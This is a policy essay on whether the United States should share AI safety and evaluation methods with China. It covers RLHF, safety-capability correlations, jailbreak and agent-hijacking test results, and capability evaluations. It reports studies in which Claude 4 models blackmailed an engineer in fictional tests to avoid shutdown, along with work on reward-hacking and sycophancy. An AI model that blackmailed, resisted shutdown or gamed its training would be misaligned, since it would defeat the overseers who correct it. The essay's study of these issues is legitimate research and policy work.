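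Sheehan offers the percentages only as an illustration and doesn't explain how anyone would measure them. Safety is the harder of the two to measure. Suppose a method made DeepSeek's models 25 percent safer on the jailbreak test that Knight and Singer cite, cutting the attack success rate from 94 to about 70 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried twice would still succeed about 91 percent of the time, so the method would give very little protection against a persistent attacker. Some models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them.

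Capability is easier to test, but the results still depend on the choice of benchmark, which is one reason estimates of the American lead differ. A method may also help the recipient more than it helped the leader, for instance if it reduces the need for computing power, which Chinese developers are short of.

Before sharing a safety method, an American laboratory could apply it to an open Chinese model and measure the effects on safety and capability. This test would show any immediate gain in capability, but not what Chinese researchers might later build on the same insight.

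### Whether China would find the methods anyway

The case for withholding weakens if Chinese researchers will soon discover the same things themselves. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) makes this argument about AI as a whole. It argues that progress depends mainly on skilled researchers and large amounts of computing power, and that China has the researchers and the United States cannot keep it short of computing power forever. Each further increase in computing power also brings a smaller improvement, which makes it harder for a leader to stay far ahead by spending more. Brundage and Werner think export controls have slowed China but only delayed when it will have very powerful AI.

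Elmgren's reply that even a lead of months could matter is strongest when progress is fast. The faster models improve, the further today's best model is ahead of the best one from six months ago. Sharing a method could therefore be harmful even if China would have found it by itself six months later.

How soon a developer rediscovers a method also depends on how much effort it puts into the problem. Competition pushes every company to look for ways to make its models more capable, while the pressure to make them safer is weaker. A leader might therefore expect China to find the withheld capability methods fairly soon and the safety methods later, if at all. That strengthens the case for sharing safety methods, because China would otherwise go without them for longer.

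But a developer that is not looking for safety methods may not use the ones it receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to use them. If DeepSeek's models are weakly protected because the company lacks interest rather than knowledge, more American advice will do little to change that.

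Sheehan adds that the American lead in safety research is not guaranteed either. Chinese researchers have been inventive with limited computing power, and the next advance in testing might come from them. If the United States had refused to share its own methods, it could then have to ask China for help.

### A deal or an exchange

Brundage and Werner don't think anyone can draw a general line between safety and capability, because the two are "deeply intertwined" in practice. They would leave the balance to negotiation, as the superpowers did with nuclear technology. In their proposed deal, the United States would reassure China's leaders that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Leaders who feared for their survival might otherwise cut corners on safety, or even go to war. Each side would need to check the other's commitments, probably by tracking computing power.

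Another proposal is for the United States to pay for work that makes everyone safer, such as repairing flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese users would get the repairs, but China wouldn't get access to the powerful AI model that found the flaws.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead of bargaining. Each country would act for its own reasons and tell the other what it has learned. Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for safety precautions, because a government that took precautions only to get more chips would take them half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the talks should not become a negotiation. They contrast their view with that of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put some limits on AI development in China and modest limits on American capabilities.

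Risk compensation gives McGuire's side an argument, because an agreement could also limit how much the recipient uses AI. But it is difficult to get China to accept one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use pressure, or "the threat of throttling", to encourage a mutual deal. An exchange of safety advice is much easier to start, but it does not require any restraint.

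*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends sharing the locations of large data centres and updates on what each country's unreleased models can do. This would help prepare for a system of checks and help each side judge whether the other was close to something catastrophic. It would give away little know-how, but the rival would learn exactly how far behind it was. Guest and Williams tried to keep that kind of information out of unofficial talks, although they did not object to governments disclosing it on purpose.

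### Opponents of any sharing

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, oppose cooperating with Beijing on AI safety. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), they recall that China agreed in 2006 to build its nuclear energy programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for American technology and data, and then to break its promises.

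The Westinghouse case is a good warning about long technical contact, but it is less relevant to sharing safety methods, because the reactor was the capability China wanted. The fear of broken promises applies mainly to deals. The Soviet Union had made no promise it could break when American officials told it about PALs, because they asked for nothing in return.

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some critics expect Beijing to use safety talks as cover for objecting to export controls. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, accepts several of the hawks' points, including that China has been slow to enforce earlier commitments on trade and cyber security. Kimmel would leave export controls to the existing economic talks and limit the safety talks to dangers that threaten both countries.

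### Proposals from Chinese researchers

Chinese experts have made most of their proposals with foreign colleagues. The steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed, as did staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

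The document, citing Bucknall and colleagues, says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", except where sensitive intellectual property is involved. But its priorities include shared filters for weapons-related training data, harder tests of cyber abilities, and deliberate retraining of open models to see how much harm they could do. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate this kind of work as free of risk, and Elmgren would avoid most of it. Sharing the results could be much riskier than agreeing that the work matters.

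In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine whether it helps to treat AI safety as a public good, something that one country can use without leaving less for others. Two of them are members of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The description fits a method with no capability externality, but if a method also narrows the leader's advantage, the leader loses something when others use it.

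The most recent joint proposal concerns verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues favoured. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop mutually trusted ways of checking AI commitments. Several Chinese researchers co-wrote it, as did Jeffrey Ding, whose study of the nuclear cases stressed trust between scientists. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

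Commentators closer to the Chinese state are more suspicious. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. An offer to share safety methods while withholding capabilities could easily feed that suspicion, since it openly aims to keep China behind.

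Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled 13 experts to find out which topics might see progress despite such mistrust. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated twelve topics for value and for the chance of progress. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair open-source software a better than even chance.

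When Kimmel combined value and feasibility across both groups, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from terrorists and other non-state actors. The sample was very small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. Still, the results show a difficulty in deciding what to share, because the subjects where the two governments' interests align most are also among those where detailed discussion would reveal the most dangerous knowledge.

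## Alignment methods: training from human feedback and interpretability

Few current proposals examine individual alignment methods. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the leading country good reason to be cautious about sharing. Researchers developed it to make AI safer, but within a few years it had also helped turn language models into commercial products.

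### How RLHF works

A language model's first round of training teaches it to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to make the useful response more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, its main language model at the time.

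OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then took between four and nine answers that the models had written to the same request and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

OpenAI used these pairs to train a separate reward model, which reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

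loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ turns a difference d between two scores into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). This is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the first answer to the second.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the estimated probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent. If the contractor preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the contractor chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as hard. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same result.

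No reward model could predict every choice, because people disagree. Two OpenAI contractors shown the same pair of responses agreed about 73 percent of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted about 70 percent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in the models' training data.

In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked. If OpenAI had trained the model on scores alone, it could have drifted towards strange answers that scored well but that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, meaning the one that had learned from the contractors' written answers:

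objective = score − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and the new model is ten times as likely as the original to give an answer, the penalty is 0.2 × log 10, or about 0.46. An answer with a score of 1.2 then counts for 0.74. The model moves away from its original behaviour only where the extra score makes up for the penalty.

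### From safety research to a product

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people cannot easily check. The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and later ones trained language models to summarise text.

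InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for the GPT-3 models it trained with RLHF. In the 2022 comparison, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT model of the same size as GPT-3 85 percent of the time. That figure fell to 71 percent when the researchers put well-chosen examples in GPT-3's prompt, so part of the benefit was available without further training.

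InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 in some ways. In tasks that required it to use only a supplied text, its answers contained made-up information about half as often (21 percent against 41 percent). It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. RLHF is therefore especially useful to a developer short of advanced chips.

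On several standard tests of reading and translation, however, RLHF made the model worse. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. A leader that judged RLHF by these tests alone would have concluded that sharing it would transfer no capability.

OpenAI published RLHF's formulas, data quantities and cost, so nobody had to decide whether to share the method with China. To collect the feedback, its researchers picked contractors with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A team that does this for months learns things about collecting good judgements that no paper contains. Ding considers this sort of tacit knowledge hard to transfer without close contact, but Chinese companies built their own chatbots without that contact.

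### Christiano and his critics

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Some people in AI safety concluded that RLHF had done harm by speeding up the race to build more powerful systems.

Christiano replied that RLHF mattered less to the business than they thought, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He argued that other developers would also have turned to RLHF as models improved, so safety researchers had only made this happen sooner. Without RLHF, he said, people would have kept underestimating the models for longer, and progress would have been more sudden once they found out what the models could do. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI closer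 by a few days.

One of the critics, Oliver Habryka, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He compared the effect of ChatGPT's success to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed more of that success to the free and convenient chat window, and to improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. Once the two had agreed on what to count as investment, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised the year's total investment by 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

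Much of the dispute depends on how well imitation alone would have worked. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained by imitating highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and saw only a modest difference between them. The two may have learned from different data, which makes the comparison less useful. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Habryka thought it commercially unviable, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess.

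The InstructGPT experiments provide better evidence. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a version trained only on written examples. This favours the critics, although it measures how often people preferred the RLHF answers, not how much better those answers were.

Christiano's estimates of days and weeks are for AI progress as a whole, but a leader deciding what to tell a rival cares more about the gap between them. A method that makes a model easier to sell also helps pay for the next one. Christiano argued that RLHF makes models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make AI dangerous, but this would not reassure a government that also wants its companies to win the market.

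### Reinforcement learning without the raters

Reinforcement learning later became one of the main ways to make models more capable. Developers replaced human raters with automatic checks wherever they could. A program can check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem or written software that passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. Developers can run these checks as often as their computing power allows, including on problems that few contractors could judge. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, acquired much of its reasoning ability this way.

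RLHF was only one source of this development. The algorithm OpenAI used to train InstructGPT came from general research on reinforcement learning, and someone would probably have combined it with automatic checks even if nobody had worked on safety. But RLHF had shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a large language model at low cost.

The new training also caused new safety problems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that laboratories have "really started scaling" training of this kind, and warns that older safety data may no longer be enough. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary conversations. The models had also learned to use software tools and work as agents, and as agents they sometimes misbehaved in ways the conversations had not covered. A leader that shared only the safety data from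 an earlier generation might therefore give its rival little protection.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

RLHF is only one case. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined the link between safety and capability across many tests. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine these into the single score that best captured the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated,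 and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 percent low. In this selection of their results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
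| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
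| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics correlated closely with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves generally did not. Ren and colleagues found such differences hard to predict from argument alone, so they recommended measuring every new test's correlation with capability.

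They were most critical of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. They found that many of its methods were general ways to make models more capable under another name. A rival could ask for help with scalable oversight and receive methods that make its models better at answering difficult science questions. Their study did not cover interpretability or anomaly detection, which Guest and Williams recommend as a subject for unofficial talks.

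Developers also have trouble telling safety work from other research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on "best-effort labels" for a single week, that about 6 percent of the company's research computing went to safety.

### Why a correlation cannot show what would leak

A leader that wants to know whether a method would strengthen its rival should not rely on these correlations. They come from comparing different finished models, whereas sharing a method changes one developer's model. Even if capable models tend to give truthful answers, a method for making answers more truthful may not make a model more capable.

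Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the score has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, so it measures little else. Researchers can still use it to compare two ways of adjusting a single model's confidence, because the model's knowledge stays much the same. Such a method might be safe to share, even though the score it improves closely tracks capability across models.

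A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a method is safe to share either. More capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks, but a particular method of resisting them might still reveal how a developer trains its models. The capability score can also leave out what a recipient values most. It includes HellaSwag, one of the tests on which RLHF made GPT-3 worse.

Testing an open Chinese model before and after applying the method would give a better answer, as long as the tests included the tasks users care about. Relying only on standard examinations would repeat a mistake that is easy to make when reading the InstructGPT results.

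### Later studies of safety and capability

More recent work supports the finding that capable models are not necessarily safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 percent) but less honest (−59.9 percent). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. It also suggests that a model's knowledge of dangerous biology may be independent of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

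Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models that can work as agents. Models that scored better on two tests of knowledge also tended to be better at completing ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 60 percent. But they tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44 percent across 21 models. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −16 percent. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when the researchers increased the number of models from seven to 18. Correlations based on a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*, can therefore change substantially when researchers add new models.

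Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies could be about equally capable yet differ widely in safety. This suggests that safety depends partly on choices developers make separately from capability, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to share safety methods without sharing capabilities. However, the companies may have differed more in effort than in knowledge.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, found that more capable models in the Claude and Gemini families were little safer than less capable ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on average at avoiding harm than the less capable Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable model tested, was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, a much less capable Chinese model. On this test, American developers had little safety advantage to share.

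These results suggest that China's models may not automatically become safer as they become more capable. That strengthens the case for sharing in one respect, because help would matter less if they did.

### Interpretability and cheaper models

RAND warned that interpretability can also strengthen a rival by giving its engineers ideas for cheaper designs, but it gave no examples and did not estimate the size of the gain.

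The clearest examples are probably H3 (2022) and Hyena (2023), two designs by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. Both were meant to replace attention, the part of a language model that compares each word with the words before it. Attention works well, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Existing alternatives needed less computation but were worse at language.

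Interpretability research helped to explain why. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. The designers of H3 turned this behaviour into a small test, found that existing alternatives to attention did badly on it, and built one that did well. A model combining H3 with a little attention generated text 2.4 times as fast as a standard model. Hyena's designers used similar tests, and their model needed 20 percent less computing power to train to the same quality as a standard one on texts of about 2,000 words or word fragments.

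Interpretability accounts for only part of these gains. The designers used it to find what their more efficient models lacked, but the efficient approach itself came from elsewhere. They also worked with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the savings might not hold at full scale. Even so, a 20 percent saving in computing power matters in a race where the lead is measured in months. If the amount needed for a given level of performance halved every year, the saving would be worth about four months of progress.

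A leader would have found this leak very hard to prevent. Anthropic's researchers were trying to understand how models learn from the text in front of them, and a reviewer checking their work for dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to stop it. Testing models before and after the research would not have helped, since the research did not change any model. The leader could share a finished tool, such as a detector for deceptive answers, and withhold the underlying findings. But the recipient would have to trust a detector it did not understand, much as Pakistan would have had to trust an American lock.

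### Teaching Claude Why

Sharing some alignment methods seems to give away much less capability. A good candidate is *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It addressed a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

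Their most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical problem and the AI gave careful advice. It worked as well as a set of direct examples 28 times its size. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader assessment, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass one kind of test.

Anthropic also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about its constitution, a written statement of how Claude should think and behave. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent. Further training with reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

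A rival would gain a fairly complete recipe. Kutasov and colleagues describe each step in producing the advice conversations and print several of their prompts in full. They also identify the most important step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. A Chinese developer could follow the same steps with its own model and statement of values. The researchers hope that other leading laboratories will use similar techniques.

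The recipient would probably gain little capability. The conversations contain ethical advice and no lessons in mathematics or programming, and the best dataset is tiny by the standards of AI training. This is an inference from the data's content, because the experiments were designed to measure misbehaviour. However, a developer could clearly use the recipe's procedure for producing varied documents to create training data on almost any subject, including programming. In this procedure, Claude lists types of document, divides them into subtypes, then writes and revises the texts.

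*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence for a related method, which adds synthetic texts about AI to a model's pretraining data. The paper reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method needs no new algorithm, so a recipient could adopt it without much help.

The method may still be hard to transfer. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may need undocumented details, and that other models may respond differently. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

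Sharing the work could also help a careless recipient look safer than it is. Training directly on situations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. A developer that wanted only a good test result could copy only that training. Its own government and the American one might then trust a model that still had the underlying fault.

### Whose values

Even a method that gives away no capability can serve purposes that the leader dislikes. According to Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT learned the preferences of contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to requests that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

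During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. As a result, the model usually did what it was told, which made it safer with well-meaning users but more dangerous with malicious ones. When researchers instructed it to be as biased as possible, its answers were more toxic than those of an original GPT-3 model of the same size.

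Teaching a model reasons instead of obedience does not remove this problem, because someone still has to choose the reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic inserts the constitution, a separate document, into the prompts that produce the training data. Anthropic has also published a related method, Model Spec Midtraining. The researchers used it to train open models, including two from the Chinese company Alibaba, to follow various sets of made-up values.

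The United States and China would agree on some of what a document like Anthropic's constitution should contain. Neither government wants an AI system that blackmails its operators or resists being shut down, and a method that prevents this protects people in both countries. But the same method could make a system more reliable at censorship or surveillance, or more loyal to a military commander. A Chinese developer could train its model on a statement of Communist Party doctrine instead of Anthropic's constitution.

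## Evaluation methods: tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they lead to

People who build a good test for a dangerous capability have to understand that capability and know how to draw it out of a model. Sheehan warns that in some areas there is only "a fine line" between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. A leader therefore may not be able to share evaluations more freely than alignment methods, even though evaluations leave the model unchanged.

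### The five parts of a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful. Testers measure separately whether the model will do it, by making harmful requests and counting the refusals. The refusal rate doesn't show how capable a model is, because even a very capable model may refuse nearly every harmful request.

To measure a capability, testers specify a threat, choose tasks that represent it, get the best performance they can out of the model (elicitation), score it, and compare the score with a threshold. In biology, the threat might be that a model's advice lets someone with little training do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. Knight and Singer propose a laboratory study to test this in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. It would measure whether people do harmless stand-in experiments faster or more accurately with AI help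 than with the published literature alone.

Elicitation in such a study involves the volunteers as well as the model. Volunteers will get more out of the model if they have practised with it or if their version does not refuse biology questions. The developer also has to set a threshold beforehand by deciding how large an advantage from AI help would lead it to add safeguards or delay release.

Studies that compare people working with and without AI help need many volunteers. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 15 with AI help and 10 without it complete the task. The advantage is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27 points, so the AI may not have helped at all. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 15 points. Few laboratories could supervise a thousand volunteers, which is probably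 one reason developers often use written questions instead.

Computer security is easier to test because a program can do the scoring. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in July 2025. The laboratory considered an attacker with some knowledge who uses a model to attack known weaknesses faster. The tasks came from Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The laboratory gave each model a computer with security tools and allowed it 30 messages and three answers per challenge.

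The laboratory proposed an early-warning threshold of 40 percent, or 16 of the 40 challenges. A model that solved more might enter the "yellow zone", where the developer should add protections before release. The best model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, solved 10.

That score may understate what an attacker could achieve, because the laboratory ran each challenge only once. An attacker can keep trying, and a model with a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge on each run has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent runs.

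### What a test can give away

A capture-the-flag challenge contains most of what a developer needs for reinforcement learning: a problem, a safe place to attempt it and an automatic check of the answer. Cybench rates the difficulty of its challenges by how long the first human team took to solve them, so a developer could start training on the easier ones. A secret set of harder challenges would be just as useful for training a better hacking model as for testing how dangerous an existing one is.

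A laboratory study is of little use for training a model because nobody could repeat it thousands of times. The choice of experiments is the sensitive part, since it can reveal which steps testers think hold attackers back.

Tasks also lose their value as tests once other people have them. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found four cases in which an OpenAI model solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. A leader therefore has reason to keep its best tasks private, even from allies.

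Elicitation methods can directly raise a model's performance. In the Shanghai tests, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved two challenges without step-by-step reasoning and seven with it. The wording of a prompt can also matter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese model scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer. The American evaluators were therefore using a Chinese elicitation method, though the prompt asks only for an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence.

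More advanced elicitation is likely to be more useful to a rival. Testers may give a model better tools, help it keep track of a long task or train it further. A set-up that helps an AI agent carry out a complicated attack would probably also help it do complicated office work.

Test results can reveal what a state fears and how much it knows. Guest and Williams note that even the choice of tests can hint at a model's abilities, and they warn that a detailed account of how a company audits its models might expose the models' design or training data. A precise threshold is also sensitive, because it shows how much help the leading state thinks an attacker would need.

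### American tests of Chinese models

To show how poorly protected Chinese models are, Knight and Singer use figures from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the models from their weights rather than through the companies' own services.

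When jailbroken, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A separate test measured hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert an AI agent from the task its user has set. R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow the malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

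Both figures measure protection against misuse and attack, so they are weak evidence of what the models can do. The largest capability gap was in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The test used downloaded weights, without any filters DeepSeek applies to its own service, so DeepSeek's app might have done better. But the test shows what anyone who downloads the model gets. Chinese developers also had reason to distrust the evaluation. NIST published the results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates", and the tests counted how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. A Chinese company could have dismissed the whole report as advertising, including the findings that would have helped it.

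In a July 2026 report, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The model seemed better protected against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models tested. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

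CAISI can publish comparisons of capability without publishing its private tasks. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from the models' successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the function RLHF uses to turn reward scores into probabilities. On CAISI's published scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves a task 10 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the stronger one solves it about 53 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 9).

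In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the American lead at about eight months. The United States therefore already tells China roughly how far behind it is, though the estimate reveals nothing about individual tasks.

### Chinese tests of Chinese and American models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests covered computer attacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-copying and collusion between agents. No model reached the red zone, where development or release should stop. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biology and chemistry.

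The laboratory tested American models alongside Chinese ones. These are some of its results:

| Model | Developer | Cybench challenges solved | Errors found in biology protocols | Dangerous biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek | 10.0% | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 25.0% | 20.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen-3-32b | Alibaba | 17.5% | 18.9% | 19.0% |
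| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 17.5% | 14.9% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 22.5% | 45.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 22.5% | 30.3% | 95.6% |

A state-backed Chinese laboratory also found that American models were generally better at refusing dangerous requests, but the gap varied by model. R1-0528 refused almost as often as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's two models differed more from each other than R1-0528 did from o4-mini.

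The biology results also show the limits of written tests. Human experts found 38.4 percent of the errors researchers had planted in laboratory protocols, fewer than o4-mini did. Every model beat the experts on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but the expert score came from only two people. Neither test shows whether a beginner with a model could do the work at a laboratory bench. The AI laboratory said that studies with human participants would measure this most directly, but it used automated tests instead.

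The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. The laboratory expanded its own set of simulated attacks to 32 environments but did not update its biology tests. It also tested protections. One sets an attacking model against a defending model to find and repair weaknesses in software. Another made a model harder to persuade, reducing shifts in its opinions by up to 62 percent without harming its general capabilities. If these results hold up, American developers might want to borrow the methods.

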